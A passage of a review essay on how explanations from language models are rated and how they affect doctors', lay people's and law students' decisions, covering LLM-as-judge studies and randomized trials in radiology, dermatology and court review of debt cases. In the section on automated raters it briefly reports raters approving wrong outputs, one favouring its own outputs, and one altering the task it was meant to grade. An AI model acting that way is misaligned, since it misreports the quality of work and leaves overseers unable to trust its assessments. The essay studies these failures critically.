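Two models, GPT-4o-mini and the small medical model HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, diagnosed every version and explained their reasoning. Two licensed doctors and two senior clinical interns, working in pairs, scored each output from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25 on seven criteria, including diagnostic precision, handling of alternative diagnoses, use of evidence and clarity of communication. Each of the 400 outputs had two raters, for a total of 5,600 scores. Agreement between the raters was high (0.802 on a scale where 1 is perfect).

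GPT-4o-mini named the right disease in 95.0% of the full reports and in 32.5% of the sparsest versions. Diagnostic precision fell to 0.453 on the sparsest versions, but the model still scored 0.881 for communication. Its score for the depth of its justifications never dropped below 0.5, even when the diagnosis was wrong. HuatuoGPT's justifications often scored 0.25 when it failed, so a reader would have had more warning.

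The fall in accuracy is weaker evidence against the models than it seems, because the full reports still contained the name of the disease, and a doctor might also fail to identify a rare condition without the main clues. The steady quality of the prose is more worrying, because the prompt asked both models to state any uncertainty clearly. Some of that quality came from the researchers, though, who told GPT-4o-mini to write as a senior diagnostician teaching a junior doctor and showed it an example of a good answer. They gave HuatuoGPT no such help.

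Ajmal M. and colleagues conclude that fluent explanations can remain persuasive when the diagnosis is wrong, but their scores support only the narrower claim that the explanations remained clear and well organised. The raters scored the diagnoses against a known answer and marked the wrong ones down, so the explanations did not mislead them. The scores do not show whether the explanations would mislead a doctor who did not have the answer.

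### A lawyer's verdict on highlighted passages

Ratings can also reveal explanations that no reader could use. Namazov and colleagues tested two techniques for highlighting the passages behind a prediction in human rights cases. The model was LEGAL-BERT, a classifier that predicts whether the court found a violation but does not generate text. One technique, MaRC, searches for a short set of passages that preserves the prediction when the rest of the text is hidden. The other, ISR, tries several ways of scoring how important each word is and picks the best one for each case.

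The researchers chose ten cases about the right to a fair trial or to private and family life. The court had found a violation in all ten. One lawyer, Expert A, read the facts and marked the passages that supported this outcome. A second lawyer, Expert B, then read three sets of passages for each case, one from Expert A and one from each technique, without the surrounding text. Expert B judged whether the passages in each set together supported a violation and whether they were enough to infer one.

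ISR's passages failed on both counts in nine of the ten cases, and MaRC's in seven. Many were fragments such as "stated that, based", or dates without the events they belonged to. Expert A selected whole paragraphs or long continuous parts that kept the order of events. MaRC highlighted more text in total than Expert A, so the problem was not simply that it selected too little.

This is one lawyer's opinion of ten cases, but the faults in the fragments are so obvious that a second lawyer would probably agree. The result is less relevant to today's chatbots, which write complete sentences. Their explanations would easily pass a readability test, so a rater would have to look for subtler faults.

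### Language models as raters

Ajmal M. and colleagues estimate that preparing and scoring their material took 1,000 hours, or about 11 minutes per score. They therefore tested whether models could do the rating. They collected 142 outputs that the experts had scored at 0.25 or lower, and gave four models each output with its case, the rubric and the correct diagnosis. They counted a model's score of 0.75 or more as approval.

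| Automated rater | Failed outputs approved |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 68 of 142 (47.9%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 80 of 141 (56.7%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 126 of 142 (88.7%) |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-8B | 138 of 138 (100%) |

In one case, a newborn had a blockage at the outlet of the stomach, but HuatuoGPT diagnosed a blockage further down, in the small intestine. Human experts gave the diagnosis zero, while automated raters gave it full marks even though they had access to the correct answer.

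GPT-4o-mini was much better at detecting wrong answers than poor reasoning. It approved only 15.5% of the wrong diagnoses, which it could check against the answer, but 97.0% of the outputs that had failed for their handling of alternative diagnoses.

Because the test set contained only failures, a rater that rejected everything would look good on these approval rates, just as it would on an overreliance rate reported alone. All four models were also small, and stronger ones might do better. The researchers report that HuatuoGPT favoured its own outputs, since it scored them 0.096 higher than the other raters did. But a rater that gives nearly every output top marks would show the same gap without any favouritism.

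Raina and colleagues gave their law students' rubric to three newer models, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7. The models' ratings were consistent with one another but still agreed only weakly with the students' ratings. This may be partly because the scores bunched near the top of the scale, which left little variation to compare.

Namazov and colleagues found a similar pattern with older open models. When three of them judged whether the highlighted passages were sufficient, the best, Llama 3.1, reached a kappa of 0.40 with Expert B, but with only 30 sets of passages, the plausible range was 0.05 to 0.71. Llama's kappa fell to 0.30 when the models were given examples of Expert B's judgments. Given a polished version of Expert B's comments, Mixtral and Gemma agreed closely with each other (0.87) but hardly at all with the expert (0.19 and 0.21), so checking one model only against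 the other would have made both seem reliable.

*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* suggests that such shared errors arise because models from the same family learn from similar data and have similar gaps in their knowledge. A GPT model may therefore approve another GPT model's mistake. This matters for the field because 90 of the 134 studies in the review used OpenAI models as raters. The review also describes raters that reward fluent or assertive writing, become more or less strict after small changes to the prompt, or report faults that do not exist, and one that altered the task it was supposed to grade.

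The review's overall figures are more encouraging, with a median kappa of 0.78 across ten studies that reported it. Raters did best on narrow tasks with explicit criteria. But a good average can hide failures on the cases that matter most. Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.78 with human annotators when it checked medical concepts in their original form, but 0.24 when it checked concepts the researchers had altered. Agreement also depends on which experts the rater is compared with. In another study, the same automated rater matched at least one expert 83% of the time but the majority of experts only 51%.

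### Scaling up from a small sample

A common compromise is to have people rate a small sample, check that a model gives similar scores, and let the model rate the rest. Petridis, Margaritis and colleagues (2025) did this in *Holistic AI in Medicine; improved performance and explainability* for xHAIM, a system that makes predictions about intensive-care patients. A classifier makes the prediction, and a separate language model writes an explanation that cites the patient's records. Two of the paper's authors, both from an operations research centre, rated 50 explanations for each of two tasks, detecting fluid around the lungs and predicting death within 48 hours. ChatGPT then rated 1,000. It first searched each explanation for problems, then used the resulting critique as a checklist for scoring.

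The argument for trusting ChatGPT's scores is that their averages are similar to those of the human raters. For factual correctness in the lung task, the two people averaged 4.26 and 3.96 out of 5, and ChatGPT averaged 4.20. But averages can match even if the raters disagree about every explanation. If a person gives one explanation a 5 and another a 3, and the model does the reverse, both average 4. Using the scores to pick out bad explanations requires agreement on individual explanations.

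In the large sample, explanations of mortality predictions scored much lower for factual correctness than those for the lung task (3.48 against 4.14), yet overall quality was almost the same (3.86 and 3.85). A hospital that looked only at overall quality would have missed the difference. None of the scores measured faithfulness, however. In one sample explanation, the language model guessed at the reasons of a separate program, writing that the classifier "likely weighed the recent trend of pulmonary improvement".

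*T-FIX* (Havaldar, You and colleagues, 2025) reduces the experts' work differently, by having them approve a list of criteria once for each task. One criterion for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is that being over 65 raises the risk. A model splits each explanation into claims, discards any that the patient's data do not support, and compares the rest with the criteria. A claim scores 1 for a full match, 0.5 for a partial match and 0 for no match. The final score is the average over all claims, with discarded claims counted as 0. An explanation with one full match, one partial match, one irrelevant claim and one discarded claim would score 0.375.

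This makes it easy to compare many models. Six commercial models scored between 0.30 and 0.56 on sepsis, far below their usual scores in psychology or astronomy. But the scores were not consistently related to whether the models' answers were right. An explanation can list the correct risk factors for sepsis and still support a false alarm. The method may also penalise a correct explanation that relies on an unusual sign missing from the list.

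### What a good rating leaves open

Ratings are a good way to find invented facts, broken citations and missing steps. Automated ratings can cover thousands of cases, including rare ones, and a hospital can repeat them whenever its software changes. Experts can then concentrate on a random sample and on the cases where automated raters disagree, although raters that share blind spots can agree and still be wrong. Ratings also help prepare experiments with people, because researchers need to know which explanations contain errors before they can measure who notices them.

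A hospital cannot learn from a rating whether its doctors would catch a wrong diagnosis. Ajmal M. and colleagues found that in 68.6% of GPT-4o-mini's diagnostic failures, the correct disease appeared in the reasoning before the wrong answer. A careful doctor might notice it and reconsider the diagnosis, while a hurried one might take its presence as proof that the model had already ruled it out. To learn which reaction is more common, researchers have to give doctors the text and record what they decide.

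## Randomized experiments with doctors and patients

Two large experiments tested how doctors diagnose when given explanations of this kind, and the results seem to conflict. In the first, radiologists did best when they saw a model's step-by-step reasoning. In the second, primary care physicians benefited least from a language model's explanations, and lay people were hurt most by them when the advice was wrong.

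### Radiologists with three kinds of advice

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) recruited 101 US radiologists with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience. Each diagnosed the same 20 cases from the Image Challenge, a quiz in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each case had about 55 words of history and one or two CT or MRI images. The journal's readers choose from a list of answers, but the radiologists had to type a diagnosis, as they would at work, and only a fully correct one counted.

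The researchers randomly assigned the radiologists to four groups. One group of 24 had no AI. The others saw advice from a 2024 version of GPT-4 in one of three formats:

- a single diagnosis with little or no explanation (24 people)
- five possible diagnoses ranked by likelihood, each with a short justification (30 people)
- step-by-step reasoning that led to a single diagnosis (23 people)

The researchers left GPT-4's mistakes in place. Radiologists who saw GPT-4's reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without AI (plausible range 5.3 to 19.2 points). The other two formats were not significantly better than no AI.

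In the table below, the first acceptance rate is for cases where GPT-4's explanation was correct, and the second is for cases where it was wrong.

| Advice | GPT-4 right | Right diagnoses accepted | Wrong diagnoses accepted | Gain over no AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 90.1% / 81.2% | 25.0% / 30.6% | 5.0 points |
| Five ranked diagnoses | 65% (first on the list) | 87.7% / 75.0% | 63.3% / 80.0% | 2.5 points |
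| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 90.8% / 94.0% | no cases / 30.4% | 12.2 points |

Overreliance was by far the highest with the ranked list. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so doctors stop considering other diagnoses. This can be only part of the explanation, because in three of the seven cases where GPT-4's first choice was wrong, the right diagnosis was already on the list, in second place.

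The amount of text does not explain the difference either, because the lists were slightly longer than the reasoning (209 words on average, compared with 189). The radiologists rated the three formats as about equally helpful, so a satisfaction survey would not have shown which one led to better diagnoses.

### The effect of the model's own accuracy

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct GPT-4's errors, which may be true compared with the ranked list. But radiologists who saw only a diagnosis accepted wrong ones about as rarely as those who saw the reasoning, so there is no sign that the reasoning helped anyone catch more errors. Radiologists who saw the reasoning also accepted right diagnoses slightly more often when the reasoning was faulty than when it was sound, which does not suggest that they were checking the steps.

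The reasoning group was 7.2 points more accurate than the diagnosis-only group, with a plausible range of 0.3 to 14.2. Part of that advantage probably came from better diagnoses by GPT-4. Asking it to reason step by step also changed its diagnoses, and it got 16 of the 20 cases right instead of 15. The diagnosis-only group accepted about 89% of the right diagnoses it saw, so one more right diagnosis in 20 would have raised its accuracy by up to 4.4 points, more than half the gap.

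The researchers checked for this problem in two ways. First, they adjusted statistically for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct, and the reasoning group still did better. Then they kept only the cases in which GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format, and the advantage was no longer significant. The second check is fairer, but it discards the cases in which the format made the most difference to GPT-4's answer, and with so few cases left it could easily miss a real effect.

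The experiment is therefore good evidence that GPT-4, prompted to reason, helped these radiologists compared with having no AI, but much weaker evidence that the benefit came from reading the reasoning.

The overreliance rates also rest on the few cases where GPT-4 was wrong, four in the reasoning format and five in the diagnosis-only format, so one unusually convincing error could shift a rate considerably. The analysis leaves out 55 of the 156 people who agreed to take part, mostly because they did not finish. If impatient radiologists were more likely to quit in one format, the remaining groups were no longer quite comparable.

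The radiologists gave no first answer of their own, so some of those who accepted a wrong diagnosis might have reached it anyway. *Large language model assistance for report-based carotid plaque AHA classification* compares physicians' answers with and without a language model on a different task, sorting deposits in the neck arteries into types. With help from DeepSeek-R1, junior physicians made their most common error 21 times instead of 88. But in 33 of 800 readings (4.1%), they were right without the model and wrong with it, mostly in borderline cases.

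GPT-4 alone did better than every group of radiologists, so the reasoning group would have scored higher by always copying its diagnosis. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning, describes an earlier trial with a much larger gap. Doctors scored 76% on open-ended diagnostic problems with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. An accurate model is not enough to improve doctors' diagnoses if they cannot tell when to follow it.

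### Lay people judging moles

In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested lay people and physicians on photographs of skin. The study appeared as a preprint in December 2025 and in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026.

In the first experiment, 623 lay people each looked at 12 photographs and decided whether each one showed a melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or a nevus (a harmless mole). Before starting, they learned the usual warning signs, such as asymmetry and an irregular border. The researchers had trained an image classifier for the experiment, and it gave a prediction for every photograph. The researchers chose the photographs so that each person saw ten right predictions and two wrong ones.

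Each participant saw the predictions in one of four ways:

- with only the classifier's confidence
- with a heat map of the image regions that had influenced the classifier
- with three similar images that had the same label
- with a written explanation from GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can process images

The classifier made the diagnosis. Xu and colleagues then gave GPT-4V the photograph and the classifier's answer and asked it to explain that answer to a lay person. GPT-4V had no access to the classifier's workings, so it could only justify the label by looking for features in the picture that fitted it, even when the label was wrong. They also told it to list only criteria it was certain of and to write nothing else, which they acknowledge may have made the tone more confident.

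This makes the explanations a poor guide to how the classifier reached its predictions, but it gives the experiment an advantage over the radiology study. The predictions were equally accurate in every group, so the classifier's accuracy cannot explain the differences between groups.

On average, the advice raised lay people's accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8%. The next table shows the change in percentage points for each type of explanation.

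| Shown with the prediction | When the prediction was right | When it was wrong | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| LLM explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

LLM explanations had the largest effect in both directions. Compared with the bare prediction, they raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the classifier was right and lowered it by a further 6.5 when it was wrong. If these effects stayed the same, LLM explanations would produce more right answers than bare predictions whenever the classifier was right more than about 58% of the time. That calculation treats all mistakes as equal, but missing a melanoma is far worse than worrying about a harmless mole. Whatever the explanation, the advice mainly helped people mistake fewer harmless moles for cancer, and their accuracy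 on melanomas hardly changed.

The difference between LLM explanations and bare predictions is less certain than it looks in the table. Neither the extra gain with right predictions nor the extra loss with wrong ones was statistically significant on its own. Together, though, they widened the gap between people's results in the two cases by a significant 11.3 points in the adjusted analysis (p = 0.032). Each person saw only two wrong predictions, so the losses are harder to estimate than the gains.

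Lay people also seemed unable to tell good explanations from bad ones. Three dermatologists rated the heat maps, similar images and LLM-written explanations for correctness and usefulness. When the prediction was right but the explanation was poor, people still gained more from the LLM's explanations than from the heat maps or similar images. When the prediction was wrong, the LLM's explanations weakened the link between people's confidence and their accuracy.

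Few of the explanations contained invented symptoms. In one case, the classifier mistook an unusual but harmless mole for a melanoma, and GPT-4V explained that "The shape of one half does not match the other half". Asymmetry is a warning sign of melanoma, but harmless moles can be asymmetrical too. A reader could confirm the statement from the picture and still reach the wrong diagnosis. In the same way, the clerk could confirm the quotation from the complaint and still get the payment date wrong. To avoid being misled, a reader needs to know how common asymmetry is in harmless moles.

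### Primary care physicians

In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians had a harder task. They saw 12 photographs of skin diseases, including Lyme disease and a rare lymphoma of the skin, and entered up to three possible diagnoses for each. The classifier was right in about 79% of cases. The physicians saw the same four kinds of explanation, but GPT-4V's text was now written for a medical reader.

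Without AI, the physicians' first diagnosis was right in only 11.5% of cases. AI advice raised this by about 21 percentage points. The bare prediction helped most (25.8 points) and the LLM explanation least (17.7). The published version gives the same ranking, according to Zewe's article for MIT's news office, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*. But the 8.1-point difference in the preprint was well within chance. The explanation's plausible effect relative to the bare prediction ranged from 20.7 points worse to 4.4 points better, so it would be premature to conclude that explanations harm doctors.

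Wrong predictions barely changed the physicians' accuracy, whichever explanation they saw. Their unaided accuracy was only 11.5%, so it had little room to fall. Usually, the physician's own diagnosis must have been wrong already, and accepting a different wrong diagnosis from the classifier left accuracy at zero. The small change therefore does not establish the resilience that Xu and colleagues see in it. To measure overreliance, the researchers would have to count how often physicians entered the classifier's wrong diagnosis.

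The evidence of underreliance is clearer. The physicians' first diagnosis was right only about a third of the time, even with advice that was right about four times in five. Their three answers included the right diagnosis in about 60% of cases, so they often seem to have listed the classifier's suggestion without putting it first. That might be sensible caution when a doctor has only a photograph, but it also means they rejected many right answers.

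The researchers gave the same task to 320 medical students to see whether expertise mattered. They called participants "deferential" if they were right only in cases where the classifier was right. After adjustment for other characteristics, physicians were 6.7 points less likely than students to be deferential. Participants who knew more about skin disease were also less likely to be deferential. The label is misleading because it also covers a person who ignores the advice but happens to miss the two or three cases the classifier got wrong, which would happen often on a task this hard.

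LLM explanations did have one apparent benefit for physicians. Confidence and accuracy were moderately correlated (0.49) among those who received them, but almost uncorrelated (0.08) without AI. Xu and colleagues suggest that physicians were wary of the text and so thought harder. If the result holds up, a clinic could use physicians' confidence to help decide which diagnoses to send to a dermatologist, even if the explanations don't improve accuracy.

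### Showing the AI's answer first

In both of Xu and colleagues' experiments, half of the participants diagnosed each photograph on their own, then saw the advice and answered again. The other half saw the advice from the start, answered, and then reconsidered with the advice hidden. Everyone made two decisions per photograph, so any difference between the groups was not simply due to the second group having less time to think.

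Answering before seeing the advice made practically no difference to final accuracy. Lay people who answered first ended up 0.5 points more accurate, and physicians who did so ended up 2.0 points less accurate. Both differences were well within the range expected from chance.

Xu and colleagues nevertheless warn against showing the advice first, mainly because it seemed to make people more deferential. The share of deferential participants was 8.4 points higher on average among lay people who saw the advice first, and 19.0 points higher among physicians who saw it first with LLM explanations. In *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Xu's department, Columbia DBMI, Xu calls the effect in physicians "particularly strong". But after the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics, the difference among physicians shrank to 12.1 points, and neither that nor the differences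 among lay people were statistically significant. The measure of deference also has the flaw described above.

When doctors receive advice may well matter, since people tend to stick to the first answer they hear. These experiments only hint at this, and some evidence favors giving advice first. Spitzer and colleagues cite a trial with simulated patients in which general practitioners diagnosed more accurately if a program suggested possibilities before they had formed their own, while later suggestions made little difference. Suggesting several possibilities may work differently from giving a single answer. A hospital that wants doctors to answer first should therefore test whether this catches enough errors to justify the extra time.

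### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Radiologists did best with reasoning and primary care physicians did worst with LLM explanations, but these results conflict less than they seem to because the two groups read different kinds of text. In the radiology study, GPT-4 wrote its reasoning as it worked towards its own diagnosis, and its diagnoses improved. In the skin study, GPT-4V explained another system's answer after the fact and could not change that answer. A hospital choosing software might reasonably prefer the first arrangement for its better diagnoses, even if no doctor read the reasoning.

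The readers also differed. The radiologists worked in their own specialty and could compare the reasoning with what they saw in the scan, while the primary care physicians were not specialists, had only a single photograph, and rarely knew the answer. An explanation may be of little use to readers who can't check it independently.

The two results are also compatible, because both are imprecise. Compared with a bare diagnosis, the plausible range for the effect of an explanation is 0.3 to 14.2 points in the radiology study and −20.7 to 4.4 points in the skin study. A real benefit of two or three points would fit both. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* reports a benefit of about that size for explanations that did not come from an LLM. Its 76 dermatologists averaged 82.7% accuracy with explanations and 79.9% with AI advice alone. Individually, 34 did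 better with explanations, 20 did worse and 22 did the same.

The two studies largely agree about catching errors, since neither gives good evidence that an explanation helped people reject more wrong judgments than they would have with the verdict alone. Radiologists accepted about as many wrong diagnoses with the reasoning as with a bare diagnosis. Lay people seem to have accepted more wrong predictions with LLM explanations, and the physicians' accuracy was too low to show an effect.

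### Outcomes that contradict the AI

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) reports two experiments on whether professional physicians would learn to distrust a faulty AI system by seeing their patients' results. The system classified fictitious patients as either highly or barely sensitive to a treatment, although all were equally sensitive. The physicians treated one patient after another and saw each result, which gave them enough information to discover the error, but they kept following the system's classifications.

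This makes it less likely that medical training protects doctors from bad advice in general. Xu argues in the Columbia article that experienced physicians check an explanation against what they already know, while less experienced people treat it as part of the evidence. The physicians in Vinas and colleagues' experiments knew nothing about the invented patients beforehand, so they could rely only on the classification and the results. They may therefore have been no better protected than a lay person looking at a mole. Teaching doctors about AI doesn't reliably solve the problem either. Sánchez describes a trial in which a model's wrong advice still misled physicians trained in AI literacy.

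The experiments studied learning from results and did not compare explanations. They are still relevant because an explanation could give a doctor a reason to reinterpret bad results. If a patient classified as highly sensitive does not improve, a fluent explanation might attribute this to some peculiarity of the patient. Researchers could test this by adding explanations to the same task and measuring how many contrary results doctors see before they stop following the classification.

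Doctors would probably learn more slowly with real patients. The physicians in the experiment saw a result for every patient, but a doctor who sends a patient home may never hear that the diagnosis was wrong. Doctors also have few opportunities to learn when a model fails if it is usually right.

### The public asking chatbots for advice

People who consult a chatbot about their health have to describe the problem and then find the useful part of the reply, whereas the lay people in the skin study received a verdict on a photograph. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested the whole process with 1,298 people. Each participant read short descriptions of medical situations, named conditions that might explain the symptoms, and chose what to do, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned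 participants to use one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or any source they would normally use, such as a search engine.

When the researchers gave the models the descriptions directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%. They did no better than people using their own sources.

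Much of the loss occurred in the conversations. People often left out details the model needed and did not always adopt its correct suggestions. Newer models may ask better questions, but the result shows why testing a model alone is a poor way to predict what its users will conclude.

Lay people in the skin study followed a clear verdict too readily, while many of those who talked to chatbots failed to get the right answer from them. Both problems might affect the same patient. Someone who omits a symptom that would have changed the model's suggestion can get a wrong suggestion with a convincing explanation that does not mention the symptom. A study of explanations for the public should therefore record what people tell the model as well as whether they believe it. Bean and colleagues did not vary the explanations, so their trial cannot show whether better ones would have helped.

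### What written cases leave out

A doctor who doubts an AI's diagnosis would normally check further, for example by examining the patient, asking another question, comparing an old scan or ordering a test. Participants in the radiology and skin studies could do none of this. An explanation might be most useful when it helps a doctor decide what to check next, and studies like these would not measure that benefit.

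Written cases can also make doctors look more careful than they are at work. The radiologists had no time limit, and GPT-4 was wrong in at least one case in five, perhaps often enough to keep them watching for errors. But wrong answers in the studies harmed nobody, which could make people less careful, so the overall bias is hard to predict. Each participant worked through only 12 or 20 cases, too few to show whether doctors learn a system's weaknesses over months or come to trust it too much.

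The studies counted mistakes without weighing their consequences. Spitzer and colleagues acknowledge that they did not assess the harm a wrong diagnosis could do. Two formats with equal accuracy might still differ in safety if one leads doctors to miss more emergencies and the other to order more unnecessary tests.

Error diagnosis is the most obvious omission. The radiologists typed a diagnosis but never had to say which step of GPT-4's reasoning was wrong. If a radiologist rejected a wrong diagnosis, the researchers could not tell whether the reasoning had exposed the mistake or the scan had looked like something else. Spitzer and colleagues had already classified the explanations as correct or incorrect, so marking the faulty sentence in each incorrect one and asking radiologists to find it would take little extra work.

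None of the participants in these studies was a decision subject either. The lay people judged photographs of strangers' skin, and no patient received a wrong diagnosis and tried to challenge it. To measure contestability, researchers could give people a wrong assessment of a described patient, with or without an explanation, and ask what they would say to the doctor. A doctor could then hear the objection and decide whether to change the diagnosis.

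The physicians could reject the advice but could not correct it. For example, a radiologist who saw that GPT-4 had misread a scan could enter a different diagnosis, but could not tell GPT-4 what the scan showed and see whether its diagnosis improved. Bean and colleagues' participants could challenge the chatbots' answers, but the trial measured which medical conditions and actions they chose, not whether their objections improved those answers.

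## Randomized experiments on legal work

The Default Assistant experiment is the closest legal counterpart to these medical trials. Law students checked real debt files with or without the tool's verdicts and quotations. Most other legal experiments measure something else, such as whether AI helps students write better memos or whether lawyers rate a document lower because they think AI wrote it.

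### The default-judgment experiment

Worledge and colleagues first checked how often the court made mistakes by auditing 188 debt cases in which the Los Angeles court had granted default judgment. About 4% had a defect that should have ruled out any judgment, such as a claim brought too late. In 10%, the amount requested didn't match the complaint and the court should have reduced it, and 32% had errors that the company should have corrected before judgment. The court's staff review up to 30,000 such requests a year, so the 4% alone could mean more than a thousand wrong judgments. The court had rejected none of 92 cases sampled from requests for judgment, although six had defects of the most serious kind.

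The tool converts the scanned files to text and retrieves the four or ten pages that seem most relevant to each legal question. GPT-4.1 extracts quotations and tables from those pages and bases its recommendation on them once they have been checked against the file. Most requirements have several parts, all of which must be met. For the payment date, the complaint must state a date, sworn evidence must support it, and the company must have sued within four years of that date. The clerk's 2019 account statement is relevant to the evidence requirement, but the model can quote it only if the search has retrieved the right page.

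Sixty-six law students took part in the experiment. They got 80 minutes of training, designed with a court attorney who specialises in these reviews, and then went to separate rooms by randomly assigned group. Each student was to review 12 cases, with up to 10 minutes per case, and mark seven requirements as "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied". Both groups had the same files and checklist, but only one saw the assistant's recommendations, explanations and quotations.

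Students with the assistant were correct about 93.6% of the time, compared with 88.3% for those without it. They were also 25.9% faster, taking about 37 seconds per requirement instead of 49. Their confidence did not rise significantly.

The same result can sound much larger when it is reported as a reduction in errors. In the May 2026 version of *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues reported an accuracy gain of 5.6% after auditing 100 cases. They also reported that students made 53% fewer errors with AI assistance on one requirement, the balance owed. Pew's *Debt Collection Lawsuits Continue to Flood State and Local Courts* (2026) then gave 53% as the reduction in errors from AI-supported review in general, but the reduction across all seven requirements in the May version was closer to 40%.

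### Fewer wrong rejections, a few more defects caught

The published rates are detailed enough to calculate the number of mistakes of each kind. Each group completed 204 case reviews, which involved 1,428 decisions about individual requirements.

| Requirement | Real defects | Defects missed, without / with the assistant | Valid requirements rejected, without / with the assistant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
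| Payment date and time limit | 32 | 3 / 1 | 42 / 23 |
| Debtor's address | 19 | 6 / 7 | 25 / 9 |
| Request matches complaint | 18 | 7 / 1 | 13 / 18 |
| Balance owed | 14 | 3 / 2 | 26 / 9 |
| Chain of ownership | 6 | 3 / 3 | 22 / 11 |
| Agreement to the debt | 0 | none to miss | 10 / 4 |
| Sworn declaration | 0 | none to miss | 7 / 3 |
| Total | 89 | 22 / 14 | 145 / 77 |

The assistant prevented 76 errors, 68 of which were rejections of papers that were in order. Preventing these rejections saves the court a second review, but it mostly helps the creditor, who avoids a delay. Debtors benefit when reviewers catch defects, and the assistant prevented eight missed defects, six of them in comparing the sum in the request with the sum in the complaint. Of the 11 defects serious enough to block a judgment, the students with the assistant caught nine and those without it caught eight.

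Accuracy is an especially poor measure here because 94% of the requirements were satisfied. Ticking "Satisfied" every time would have produced 89 errors, two fewer than the students with the assistant made, and would have missed every defect.

Discrimination is a fairer measure of the assistant's effect and gives a more favourable result. When all the decisions in each group are pooled, d′ for telling satisfied requirements from unsatisfied ones is about 1.9 without the assistant and 2.6 with it, while the criterion is nearly the same (−0.28 and −0.29). The students with the assistant were better at sorting the files and no more inclined to approve them, but in several of the earlier experiments AI advice mainly made people say yes more often. The pooled figure is rough because it mixes easy and hard requirements and treats many students as one, but it gives a court a better reason to be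 interested than the 6.0% does.

### When the assistant was wrong

On the same 1,428 questions, the assistant alone made 106 errors and the students who used it made 91, though Worledge and colleagues did not show that the difference was more than chance. In the radiology experiment, by contrast, GPT-4 alone did better than every group of doctors.

Worledge and colleagues report that students caught most of the assistant's mistakes. If so, the students accepted at most 52 wrong recommendations, and at least 39 of their 91 errors came from overruling the assistant when it was right. Underreliance therefore caused a substantial share of their errors, even though they followed the great majority of correct recommendations.

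The paper counts a case as overreliance only if a student with the assistant accepted its wrong recommendation and a student without the assistant answered the same question correctly. The second student's answer stands in for what the first would have done alone. Like the measures based on a person's own first answer, this one leaves out cases where the unassisted answer was also wrong. By this measure, overreliance affected only a few cases per requirement but appeared across the requirements, and correct recommendations prevented more errors than wrong ones caused.

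The students did not have to say what was wrong with a recommendation. A student who rejected a bad one may have opened the quotation and noticed that it came from the wrong document, or may have found the answer in the file without reading the explanation. The website recorded decisions, time and confidence. If it had also recorded which quotations the students opened, the researchers could at least have checked whether those who caught a mistake had looked at the quoted evidence.

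### How much the explanations contributed

Worledge and colleagues chose quotations over free-form reasoning because earlier research suggested that people rely less on wrong advice when they can check it against evidence. Their experiment did not test this, because no group saw the recommendations without the quotations.

The recommendations alone could account for most of the gain. A student who copied every recommendation without reading the explanations would have been about 4.3 points more accurate than the students without the assistant. The actual gain was 5.3 points. The quotations may have added the remaining point by helping students overrule the assistant, or students may have overruled it using the files alone. The quotations may also have made some wrong recommendations more convincing.

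*Building a Better Lawyer* (Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, 2024) varied the form of AI help in an experiment with 206 law students. Some got AI highlighting on legal complaints and others got AI summaries. According to Worledge and colleagues, highlighting cut the time by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. This fits the idea that lawyers benefit more from a pointer to the right passage than from a restatement of it. But the highlighting didn't come with a verdict, so these results don't show whether it would help a reviewer notice that a verdict rests on the wrong passage.

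### How well the experiment matches the court

The design probably made the unassisted students look better than court staff would, because it gave them 10 minutes per case instead of about four and a checklist that is not part of the court's standard procedure. The students caught eight of 11 blocking defects, while the court had caught none of the six in its sample. A paper checklist and a few more minutes might therefore bring much of the benefit, and a court could try that without AI. But court staff often have months of practice and feedback from judges, which may make them better than students at spotting a bad recommendation.

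Any requirement still unfinished after 10 minutes counted as "Satisfied". That was the correct answer for 94% of requirements, so running out of time would usually have raised a student's accuracy while also hiding defects. Few students can have run out of time often, since an unassisted review took just under six minutes on average. The comparison also uses only 204 reviews per group, although each group would have produced about 400 if all 66 students had completed 12 cases. Worledge and colleagues do not explain the difference.

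The labels also limit what the experiment can show. The three annotators agreed only moderately on the balance owed and the payment date, two of the requirements where the assistant seemed to help most. Any two annotators agreed on the payment date 88% of the time, and students with the assistant matched the majority label just as often. The assistant also breaks the requirements into the same parts as the annotators' guidelines, and its developers adjusted its instructions using 20 cases with the annotators' labels. Some of its apparent accuracy may therefore be agreement with one careful reading of the statute, and some of the unassisted students' "wrong" rejections may have been defensible.

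### Learning with AI and working without it

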